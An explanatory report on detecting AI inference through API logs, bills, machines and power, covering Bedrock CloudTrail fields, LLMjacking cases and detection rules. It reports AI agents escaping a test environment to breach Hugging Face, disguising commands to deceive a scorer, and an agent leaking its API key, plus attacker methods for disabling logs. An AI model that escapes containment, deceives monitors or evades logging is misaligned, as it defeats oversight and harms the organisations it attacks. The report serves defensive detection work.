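# Detecting AI inference from the traces it leaves: API logs, bills, machines and power

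## What does it mean to detect AI inference, and who can see it?

AI inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question, a translated page or code. It uses the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights), which are set earlier, during training. Detecting inference means working out from records or physical traces that someone has run a model and, if possible, how heavily. Companies do this to find misuse of accounts they pay for, and security teams do it to find AI programs that nobody approved. Researchers have also proposed it as a way to check what large computing sites are used for.

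Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. They handle a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, which it uses for everything it writes afterwards. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. The phases place different loads on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large models. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy and draws high power for a short time, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains. During decode, the chip mostly waits on memory and draws less power over many more steps. Models that reason at length before answering spend more than 99% of their time in decode, according to measurements in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

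### Commercial and self-hosted models

Most people who use a model don't have a copy of it. A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, keeps the model on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which other programs use to send requests. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to serve and charge. The provider records these requests in an API log.

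Some developers publish their models instead. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone with suitable hardware can self-host such a model on a machine they own, rent or have taken over.

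An open-weight model need not be self-hosted, because "open-weight" describes the model and "self-hosted" describes where it runs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists several other arrangements. Inference platforms run open-weight models for paying customers, so an open-weight model can leave a log and a bill like any other. Aggregators resell many providers' models through a single API. Gateways and relays pass requests along, sometimes under a domain name with no obvious link to AI. Most agent programs let the user switch among these routes with one setting, so the route alone is a poor basis for detection.

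### Why look for the computing?

The case for watching inference rests largely on AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, software tools carry them out, and the results go back to the model for the next choice. Each call to the model is inference, so an agent cannot act without it. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. On average, one instruction from a person led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool uses.

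Two 2026 reports from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, show why this dependence matters. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, March 2026) concerns AI systems that could run long cyberattacks as capably as today's best criminal groups, without meaningful human direction. Such a system would have to set up its own infrastructure and obtain computing power and money to keep going. In the May report, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) explain why existing defences may miss it. Security tools rely on patterns that recur, such as a known file, a known address or an operator's habits. An agent can write fresh code for each target and change tactics when one fails, so the patterns that identify it would be harder to establish and would go out of date sooner.

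An agent needs a model however much its behavior varies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest, as one line of research, working backwards from what an agent needs, such as computing resources and a model, to the traces those needs leave. For example, PROMPTFLUX, malicious software that Google documented in 2025, asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. A defender who searches for the old code will not find it, but the calls to Gemini recur, and most legitimate software has had no reason to make them.

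Canale and Soulis reach a similar conclusion from the more ordinary problem of unapproved agents on office computers. They point out that any agent can be given a "behavioural twin", which is the same program issuing the same commands over the same pattern of connections, but talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that considers only behaviour can't distinguish the two, so it either flags the harmless twin or misses the agent. In a test on one Windows workstation, with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. A detector that also checked the identity of the remote service flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the test is too small to rank detectors, and they did not try richer behavioural features such as the timing of a model's replies. The test does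 show why it is better to start by looking for programs that communicate with a model than for programs that act like agents.

Sources disagree about how much the dependence on computing helps a defender. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes an "inference chokepoint". A small number of providers run the most capable models, so an agent that relies on one of those models must send its reasoning through a provider. A cybersecurity director interviewed for the paper called monitoring traffic to those providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." But the paper also finds that so many legitimate programs now call the same providers that traffic volume alone is an unreliable sign. Attackers can also split their work between providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and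 GPT-4.1, so each provider could see only part of the activity.

Open-weight models are the larger difficulty, because no provider stands between the user and the model. Several of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees played this down; a software engineer said that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart." However, Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.1 outscored Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis. This is compatible with the engineer's remark, because a strong open-weight model may not fit on a cheap computer. The cybersecurity director put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen GPUs. Someone has to buy or rent that equipment, house it and supply it with electricity, so other people could notice the computing even though no provider sees it.

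### Who can see what

| Observer | Model used through a provider | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Each request, with its account, time, model and token counts; often the text too, unless the customer has switched off that logging | Nothing |
| Account holder | Usage and charges on its own account | No token charges; at most a bill for rented hardware |
| Network owner | Encrypted connections to the provider or an intermediary, with times and volumes, but not the text or the program responsible | Nothing if program and model share a machine; internal connections if they do not |
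| Machine owner | The program making the calls, its settings and often a local log | Model files, memory use, GPU activity and the program using the model |
| Cloud host | Rented machines and their outside connections, if the calling program runs there | Which account rented which GPUs, for how long and how heavily it used them |
| Electricity supplier or inspector | Total power use of the provider's data centre, with no view of single customers | Total power use of the site, in which a large cluster shows more readily than one machine |

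The most informative traces are the hardest for an outsider to reach. Bollinger and colleagues sort traces into three tiers: open traces that anyone can collect, semi-open traces that require access to a platform or network, and closed traces that require internal access, legal process or presence at the machine. An outsider can see almost nothing when a company runs an agent entirely inside its own cloud account. When the agent program runs on a local machine and the model runs at a provider, every call produces a connection to the provider and usually a lookup of the provider's name. When the agent and model both run locally, Bollinger and colleagues describe the external traces as "close to zero."

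The machine's owner can see more than the table may suggest. Claude Code and Codex both save a log of each session by default, and Zhu and colleagues could reconstruct the time and token count of each model call from those files, without the providers' help. Cloud hosts hold useful records too, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each host's records cover only its own customers and that no host has records of machines on a customer's own premises.

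### An agent that makes 2,000 requests a day

An agent that makes 2,000 requests a day, each with 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, reads 40 million tokens and writes 2 million each day. If it runs around the clock, it makes a request about every 43 seconds.

Those figures are plausible for a busy agent. The 357,161 model calls in Zhu and colleagues' collection averaged about 154,000 input tokens and 520 output tokens, so the agent here reads much less per call than a typical coding agent and writes about twice as much. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a highly active agent could output more than 5 million tokens a day, and this agent outputs less than half that. But the request count would be extraordinary for a person at a desk. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' collection averaged about 8,300 calls each over roughly eight months, and this agent makes that many in a little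 over four days.

Suppose an operator first runs a workload through a provider, which logs 2,000 requests a day under one key and charges for 42 million tokens. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which made up 95.7% of the input in Zhu and colleagues' data, so the charge depends on repetition as well as volume. The operator then moves the same work to an open-weight model on their own machine. The provider's log entries and token charges stop, but the machine still has to process 42 million tokens a day. At 61 tokens a second, the median decoding speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for Codex, writing 2 million of those tokens one after another would take about nine hours, though a self-hosted machine may be faster or slower.

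### Four different claims

Evidence about this agent might support any of four claims: that inference took place, how much took place, who was responsible, and what it was for. Investigators can easily move from one claim to the next, but evidence for the first often does not support the second.

A provider's log shows almost conclusively whether inference took place and how much. Physical traces are weaker evidence of both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. An inspector who cannot tell whether a load is AI has no basis for counting tokens.

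It is harder to establish who is responsible for the inference. An API key identifies an account, but several people or programs may share the key, or a thief may be using it at the owner's expense. For self-hosted machines, one of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees said that a local agent leaves traces indistinguishable from those of a person using the same computer.

Usage records reveal the least about purpose. The agent's 40 million tokens in and 2 million out could come from reviewing a company's code or from probing a stranger's network. Canale and Soulis observe that a connection to a model shows that a program communicates with the model but not that it acts on the answers, so a chat program and an agent can look the same. Even grouping requests into tasks takes work. *SMetric* (2026) describes two traces from a commercial coding-agent service in which the text appeared only as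 hashes, which reveal repetition but not wording. The requests had no session identifier, so the researchers had to reconstruct which ones belonged together.

Sometimes everyone knows who is running what, but not for what purpose. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry whose authorised logistics agent gradually reroutes supplies in ways its commanders never intended. The agent's account is valid and its usage might look normal. The problem would be exposed only if someone compared the agent's decisions with the ministry's orders.

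### How to judge a detection method

Two numbers describe how well a detection method performs. The detection rate is the share of true cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Either means little alone, since a method that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports both. On simulated data, with an operator who did not try to hide, its method caught at least 96% of training runs at sites that had declared only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

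Whether an alarm is worth believing also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Suppose that an inspector applies a test of that quality to 10,000 recordings, ten of which contain a hidden training run. The test flags nine or ten of the real cases and about 100 innocent ones, so roughly one alarm in eleven is genuine. If 1,000 of the recordings contained a training run, the same test would give about 960 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are genuine is

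*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Misuse is probably rare among an AI provider's accounts, and hidden agents are rare among the programs on an office network. A method for detecting either therefore needs a false-alarm rate well below 1%, or a second source of evidence to check its alarms, before anyone relies on it to cut off a customer.

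## What do the logs of a commercial AI service record?

A commercial AI service can log both a call and its content. The call record shows who made the request, when, from where, to which model and whether it succeeded, while the content record holds the prompt and the answer. Services often handle the two separately, with different defaults and prices, so a customer may know that someone called a model 2,000 times but have no way to find out what they asked.

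The provider also has logs that its customers never see, and it may keep text to check for misuse. A customer investigating a stolen key works from the records the provider shares. Amazon Bedrock is a useful example because its documentation describes these records in detail. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses Bedrock to sell access to models from Anthropic and other developers. CloudTrail is AWS's general log of actions in a customer's account.

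### One request, field by field

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes sample entries for model calls. The table lists the fields that matter most to an investigator.

| Field | What it holds | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time, to the second | Entries do not appear in order in the log files |
| Identity | The account, the user or role, and the identifier of the access key | A thief using the key appears under its owner's name |
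| Source address | The internet address that sent the request | A relay's address hides the addresses behind it |
| User agent | The calling program, its version and often the operating system | The caller's own software supplies this text |
| Region | The AWS region that recorded the call | The model may have run in another region |
| Model | The model's identifier | A streamed call's completion entry holds it in a different field |
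| Error code | The reason for failure, if the call failed | Honest mistakes and deliberate probes can produce the same code |
| Token counts | Input and output tokens, in a separate entry for streamed calls | The sample entry for an ordinary call has none |
| Prompt and answer | Nothing | The customer must turn on a different log |

The identity field also shows what kind of credential the caller used. A long-term access key belongs to a named user and works until someone disables it; its identifier begins with "AKIA". A program can instead take on a role, which is a set of permissions, using credentials that expire. Bedrock also issues API keys like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and CloudTrail marks every call made with a Bedrock API key. The distinction is useful because intruders on all the large clouds usually prefer long-lived credentials, according to *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide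 by the security company Red Canary.

Many programs ask for a streamed answer, which arrives in pieces as the model writes it, so its length is unknown when the call begins. CloudTrail therefore adds a second entry with the token counts when the stream ends. In AWS's sample, that entry shows 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens for a call that one region recorded and another region ran. The second entry repeats the name, identity and address of the first, and only the event type distinguishes them. If the agent that makes 2,000 requests a day streamed all its answers, CloudTrail would record 4,000 entries a day. Counting every entry would give twice the true number of calls, but adding up the token counts would still give the correct 42 million.

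### What AWS keeps by default

CloudTrail is on by default when a customer opens an account, and it logs the main Bedrock calls at no extra cost. The built-in history goes back 90 days, according to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, part of a catalogue of attack techniques. To keep a longer record, the customer must set up a "trail", which copies entries into the customer's own storage. If a company discovers in October that someone stole a key in early June, the June entries will be gone unless it already had a trail. AWS also warns that a search restricted to changes will hide model calls, because they change nothing in the account and CloudTrail classes them as read-only.

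These defaults apply to bedrock-runtime, one of Bedrock's two web addresses for model calls. The other, bedrock-mantle, accepts requests written for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces. CloudTrail does not log model calls there unless the customer turns that on and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. It does log requests for the list of models by default, so a customer could see that someone requested the list but not see the model calls that followed. Calls through bedrock-mantle also carry a different service name, so searches written for bedrock-runtime will miss them even when logging is on.

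AWS leaves the content log off by default. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes how a customer can turn it on, region by region, for calls through bedrock-runtime. The log cannot yet capture calls through bedrock-mantle. Each entry contains the time, the caller's identity, the model, both token counts and the text of the request and response. The listed fields do not include the source IP address, so an investigator who wants to know where a prompt came from has to match the entry to its counterpart in CloudTrail.

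Each log entry also holds at most 100 KB of the request and 100 KB of the response. Anything larger goes to S3, Amazon's file storage service. At roughly four characters a token, the example agent's 20,000-token inputs take about 80 KB, which just fits. The average input in Zhu and colleagues' coding-agent logs, about 154,000 tokens, would take around 600 KB. A customer that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's log-search service, and sets no S3 location may therefore lose the text of its longest agent sessions.

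One record falls between the two kinds of log. Bedrock customers can apply "guardrails", filters that check prompts and answers, and CloudTrail can log each check. In an AWS example, a filter blocked a prompt as violent, with high confidence, and also found an email address. An investigator would learn the category of the request without seeing its text. The customer has to enable and pay for this logging as well.

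### Other clouds and direct access

Azure and Google Cloud also require extra setup for fuller records. In a 2025 comparison, Red Canary found that Azure's standard logs contain only some of the relevant information about each use of an OpenAI model. The company recommends putting a gateway that records every request in front of the service, and calls visibility without one greatly limited. Google Cloud keeps an administrative audit log that customers cannot switch off. Red Canary lists model execution among the activities in that log, but fuller records of individual operations require an extra setting and can add to the cost.

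When a customer calls OpenAI or Anthropic directly, there is no cloud host in between to keep a separate log. The provider holds the main record of the call, and the customer has the provider's usage pages and anything its own programs saved. The programming library alone does not show which route a call took. AWS lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's libraries among the tools that can call bedrock-mantle, so a program built with OpenAI's library may leave its records with Amazon.

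### The first documented LLMjacking case

LLMjacking means using someone else's paid or self-hosted AI model without permission, usually with stolen credentials. The cloud-security company Sysdig described the first documented case in May 2024. The intruders took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and tried them on Anthropic's Claude models in Bedrock. The script they used could test credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Azure and Google's Vertex AI.

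At this stage the intruders ran no real prompts. The CloudTrail entry published by Sysdig shows a call to Claude 2 with an impossible limit on the length of the answer. The call failed with a "ValidationException" error, which confirmed that the credentials worked and the model was available. If the credentials had lacked permission, the error would have been "AccessDenied". Sysdig wrote a detection rule that flags any Bedrock model call ending in "ValidationException". A developer's malformed request would also trigger the rule, so someone still has to check the address and the user agent to distinguish a mistake from stolen credentials.

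In this case the user agent matched OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that gives many people access to a pool of AI accounts without showing them the credentials. Sysdig concluded that the intruders probably meant to sell access. When a key sits behind such a proxy, the entries under that key may come from many strangers.

The intruders also requested the account's content-logging settings. Sysdig had turned content logging on to study the attack, but most victims would not have, and OAI Reverse Proxy's developers say it will not use an AWS key with logging enabled. If resellers generally follow that policy, they avoid the accounts that would record their customers' prompts, so investigators will rarely have the text from real LLMjacking.

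Sysdig estimated that an intruder could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. It assumed that the intruder would use the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens (500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 = $46,080). This is a maximum based on 2024 quotas and prices, and no victim Sysdig described received such a bill.

### Rules that read a sequence of events

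Sysdig's rule examines one entry at a time. Elastic, a company that makes software for searching logs, published a rule that looks for two events in order. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* groups CloudTrail entries by access key and raises an alert when both of these happen within 15 minutes:

1. A long-term key, with an identifier beginning "AKIA", successfully requests the list of available models.
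2. The same key successfully calls a model.

Either event alone is routine, but Elastic considers the combination suspicious because legitimate programs in regular service almost always run under roles with short-lived credentials. A finished program also has its model's name in its settings, so it seldom needs to request a list of models. Someone who has just obtained a stolen key doesn't know what it can do, so requesting the list is the natural first step. Every ten minutes, the software searches the previous thirty minutes, so it can still catch a pair of events that falls across two runs.

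Elastic expects false alarms from developer testing. An engineer who tries out Bedrock with a personal long-term key will list the models and then call one, as a thief would. Elastic advises finding the key's owner, checking whether the source address fits, searching code and build logs for a leaked copy of the key, and seeing whether a burst of calls follows. It publishes no detection or false-alarm rate for the rule. In a company where many engineers work this way, innocent matches could easily outnumber thefts.

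The rule requires a successful call, so it would miss the failed probe in Sysdig's case, although Sysdig's own rule would catch it. It also misses a thief who has temporary credentials or already knows which model to call. It misses activity on bedrock-mantle too, because CloudTrail records that activity under a different service name and different action names.

If the operator of the example agent uses a long-term key to list the models at 9:00 and starts the agent at 9:05, the rule raises one alert, whether or not the operator had permission. It then raises no alerts for the agent's 2,000 calls a day, because nobody lists the models again. A defender needs a baseline for normal use to notice that volume. But for an organisation that doesn't use AI services at all, Red Canary suggests that an alert on any model call may be enough and should produce few false alarms.

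### What blinds this evidence

The most common gap is probably the content of the calls, because nobody enabled content logging. AWS observes that intruders do not usually turn it on in the accounts of customers who have no AI applications of their own. Without it, the victim can count the calls and see which models the intruders used, but cannot recover the prompts.

An intruder with enough permissions can also turn off the content log or redirect it. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a copy of another Elastic rule, warns that this can disable every detection that relies on prompts and answers. CloudTrail still records the change, so an investigator can see when it was made and whose credential was used.

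Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* covers a narrower version of the same problem. Bedrock API keys are meant for calling models, but their standard permissions also let the holder delete guardrails and disable logging. The rule raises an alert when someone uses a key to attempt such a change, even if the attempt fails. Elastic expects false alarms from approved maintenance software that makes the same changes.

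Shared keys also make it harder to tell who made each call, since 2,000 calls under one credential could come from a single agent or from 40 employees making 50 calls each. Source addresses and user-agent strings may help distinguish these cases. Bedrock also lets callers label their requests, for example with a team's name, and AWS includes those labels in the content log. Because the labels are optional and callers write their own, they can sort honest traffic but can't prove who sent a request.

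Under a zero-retention contract, which companies with confidential data have good reasons to want, the provider agrees not to keep prompts and answers after responding. It still has to count tokens for billing, so evidence of how much inference it ran may survive. The text survives only if the customer saved a copy, and that copy won't include requests made by a thief using the customer's key from another machine.

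### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs the events from its internal records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both OpenAI and METR had much more data than an API customer would receive, including full transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so the case shows roughly the most that can be learned from logs after the event.

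OpenAI's logs contained warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services, inside its research systems. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory, an internal software-package server, as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert followed an outage, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later. The agents then found new ways out and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier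 response.

The alert that finally led responders to the connection came on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced a breach without knowing who was responsible. The alert was for unusual activity by accounts on the package server, and at first nothing tied it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach, and that it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. Each company had part of the evidence for a week, but neither could identify the incident until they compared records.

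OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system reads what a model writes, so the claim is about the value of content logs. OpenAI made this claim with hindsight about a known case and gives no false-alarm rate.

METR had two main sets of records. One came from the package server and held about 1.2 million entries, which METR reduced to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other held about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents had shared credentials on the server, so METR could not tell from a login which agent had acted. It traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against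 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

To find out how much was missing, METR sampled 100 random messages and looked for the action behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. Some gaps arose when the agents' computing environments reset and lost recent history.

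Some of the surviving records were false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised actions to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read them, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless the two refer to different logs. In either case, a record made inside an environment that an agent controls is weaker evidence than one made outside it.

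The transcripts were also too long for METR's researchers to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI initially allowed them 40 million tokens a minute, as much as the example agent reads in a day, and later raised the limit to 400 million. The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits. The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no case in which they lied, but said it was not confident it would have noticed.

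## What can a bill show, and how soon?

A bill adds up an account's use over a period and puts a price on it without listing the requests, so it holds much less than an API log. But somebody at the company has to pay the bill, even if nobody there reads the logs.

### How tokens become charges

Providers usually set a price per million tokens for each model. Google's *Billing*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, lists four things that count towards the charge: input tokens, output tokens, cached tokens and the length of time that Google stores cached tokens. Output usually costs several times as much per token as input. Cached tokens are the recently processed input that providers discount. Leaving storage aside, the charge for a period is

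fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price.

Prices vary between models and change often, so the calculation below assumes round prices of $3 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.30 per million of cached input and $15 per million of output. The calculation is for the agent that makes 2,000 requests a day. The right-hand column assumes that 95.7% of the input is cached, as in Zhu and colleagues' coding-agent logs.

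| Part of the daily charge | No caching | 95.7% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 40 million tokens, $120.00 | 1.72 million tokens, $5.16 |
| Cached input | None | 38.28 million tokens, $11.48 |
| Output | 2 million tokens, $30.00 | 2 million tokens, $30.00 |
| Total | $150.00 | $46.64 |

The choice of model can change the bill even more than caching does. A model at five times the price would raise the totals to $750 and $233, and one at a tenth of the price would lower them to $15 and just under $5. The same work would cost $672 a day at $16 per million tokens, the average price in Sysdig's 2024 estimate.

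A total in dollars is therefore a poor measure of how much inference took place. At the assumed prices, $150 could pay for the agent's day without caching, for 10 million output tokens alone, or for 500 million cached tokens. Google lets customers break the total down by billable item, so an investigator who knows the price of each item can calculate the token counts. Even then, the investigator can't tell how many requests were made, because 40,000 short requests can use as many tokens as 2,000 long ones.

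Failed requests are mostly missing from the bill. Google doesn't charge for tokens when a request ends in an error, although the request still counts against the customer's quota. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer says a thief used the customer's key to make more than a billion requests in about a month. According to the customer, Google refused 99% of them for exceeding its limits, and the $6,909 bill covered only the rest. Nobody has verified this account, but it fits Google's stated rules. The failed probes that Sysdig found in the first LLMjacking case would likewise have added nothing to the victim's charges, so a bill cannot give the early warning that a log can.

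### Counters, reports, alerts and caps

Customers can track their spending through usage counters, which add up requests or tokens, and cost reports, which show the charges for that use after discounts and credits. A budget alert sends a message when costs pass a chosen amount, but only a hard cap stops the service.

Google publishes delays for several of these tools in its Gemini billing guide and in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Nambi (2026) announced the newest tools that July in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. A forum answer in *charges exceed budget notifications by multiples* quotes AWS's warning that a customer may overspend before an alert arrives. A reply to shivaram in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis* quotes a similar warning from Google.

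| Tool | Stops use? | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API cost graphs | No | Up to 24 hours |
| Google Cloud cost reports | No | Usually within a day, sometimes longer |
| Budget alerts from AWS and Google Cloud | No | Some delay, with no length given in the warnings |
| Google Cloud early anomaly alerts | No | Sent before the actual costs appear in reports |
| Gemini API project cap | Yes | About 10 minutes |
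| Google Cloud spend cap | Yes | Minutes |
| Gemini prepaid balance | Yes, at zero | Usually minutes |

A spending cap can take effect before costs appear in reports because it uses rougher numbers. Google Cloud estimates the cost of recent use from list prices, ignoring discounts and credits, and pauses the service when the estimate passes the cap. Exact costs take longer to process.

In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a customer says that data on a $14,000 bill took ten hours to appear. PPC Land's *google finally adds gemini api spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who saw charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes after deleting every key. Late reporting could explain that rise, since a bill can keep growing after use has ended.

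The caps don't prevent all overspending either. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* makes the customer responsible for anything spent during the ten-minute delay. Google's billing guide says agent sessions and large batches of requests may exceed a project's cap. A Google Cloud spend cap covers one service in one project, so it doesn't stop a thief who is using another service or project. If an administrator lifts the cap to restore service, it won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount.

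A prepaid balance can also limit the damage, because Google stops all the account's Gemini keys when the balance reaches zero. Many customers will weaken this protection by turning on automatic top-ups, which Google recommends so that programs don't stop mid-task. A thief can then keep spending through one top-up after another. Customers can restore some of the protection by setting a monthly limit on automatic top-ups.

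### From $180 a month to $82,314 in two days

Large charges can build up between two checks of a bill. In February 2026, a thief used a stolen API key to run up $82,314.44 in Gemini charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The account belonged to a software company in Mexico with three developers, which usually spent about $180 a month on Gemini. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, dates the theft to 11 and 12 February. Both articles rely on a Reddit post by one of the developers.

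The spending was easy to recognise as abnormal because it averaged about $41,000 a day, nearly 7,000 times the usual $6. It was also close to the theoretical maximum of $46,080 a day that Sysdig had calculated in 2024. Larger losses followed elsewhere. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites a Google report of victims who lost more than $100,000 in a day.

The developers had little time to catch the theft. The thief spent an average of about $29 a minute. At that rate, a cost graph that ran 24 hours late would have shown the first dollar after the thief had spent $41,000. With a ten-hour delay, the figure would have been about $17,000. A hard cap that acted ten minutes late would have let through the cap plus about $290, although the excess could have been larger if the thief spent faster than average during those ten minutes.

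The developer who described the case asked for spending caps on each API and an automatic freeze when usage jumps. Google now offers project caps and also limits each account's monthly spending, but the account limit protects small customers less than it seems to. It starts at $250 on the lowest paid tier and rises to $2,000 and then to at least $20,000 as the customer's total payments grow. A customer who spends $180 a month will have paid more than $1,000 by the sixth month, and Google will then automatically move the account to the highest tier. The limit is then more than 100 times the customer's normal monthly spending, and only a lower cap set by the customer would stop a thief sooner.

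The charges showed that someone had mainly used Gemini 3 Pro's image and text models, but not what the images or text contained or how the thief got the key. Maruccia reports claims that the developers had published the key in a code repository, which they dispute. Google replied that customers must protect their own credentials, and had not reduced the bill when Maruccia wrote.

Google applies its tiers and caps to accounts and projects, and adds together the use of all the keys in a project. A company with several keys in one project can tell from the total that something is wrong, but not which key was stolen, so it has to check the logs or replace every key.

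### Three weeks of free credits

Nobody had to pay for the tokens in METR's case, and the theft lasted about ten times as long. METR (2026) describes how an attacker stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks. The credits were worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* also distinguishes the credits' commercial value from a direct loss.

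The key was on a machine that a METR researcher had rented from AWS to run AI agents. The researcher had put the agents' control page on the internet behind a Google login, but an error in the page's AI-written code silently turned the login off. The attacker found the page and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent revealed.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the extra use:

- Its staff were used to large volumes of tokens. Tests of unreleased models also produced many strange errors, including messages about exceeded limits that often had nothing to do with high usage. Staff had learned to discount the very messages that a heavy thief might cause.
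- Its internal usage dashboard did not show every user the data on requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a limit. Some of the people who might have questioned those refusals therefore couldn't see them.
- METR was not paying for the tokens, so its spending had no natural ceiling. At the time it also had no way to put a spending limit on this kind of key.

The scale of METR's normal work makes the first reason easier to believe. Its later investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion legitimately used about $400,000 of API credits. An organisation that can spend that much on one project could mistake a thief's $29,000 a day for a colleague's experiment. The same amount would have been unmistakable at the Mexican company. A bill's value as evidence therefore depends heavily on what the customer usually spends.

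Because METR was using free credits, it also had no unpaid invoice or declined card to prompt someone to investigate. A provider could still warn such customers by calculating what their use would cost without the credits. Google Cloud's spend caps already ignore credits when they estimate costs, so a similar cap should work on free use too. METR eventually recognised that none of its evaluations explained the increase, then traced it to the researcher's machine. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and begun to monitor them for unusual use.

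### Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a theft that happened too fast for any of the billing tools to catch. In May 2026, CrowdStrike, a security company that watches its customers' systems for intruders, found someone using a stolen long-term key to reach models through a cloud service. The first calls failed, partly because the account's owner had never completed a required form. The intruder obtained administrator rights, probably submitted the form, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

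The example agent would need almost 100 days to make that many requests. The flood ended when the service began throttling, which means refusing requests above a set rate. Throttling depends on counts of requests or tokens, not their cost, so it can work much faster than a spending cap. A customer can likewise ask for a low rate limit on a little-used account. That limit multiplied by the token price is also the most a thief could spend in a minute.

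CrowdStrike calls the impact significant, but its report does not give the final bill, as Shivam points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. If each request had cost 7.5 cents, like one from the example agent without caching, the flood of requests would have cost about $15,000. The true figure could be far from this, because the requests varied in length and used many models, and an unknown share ended in errors.

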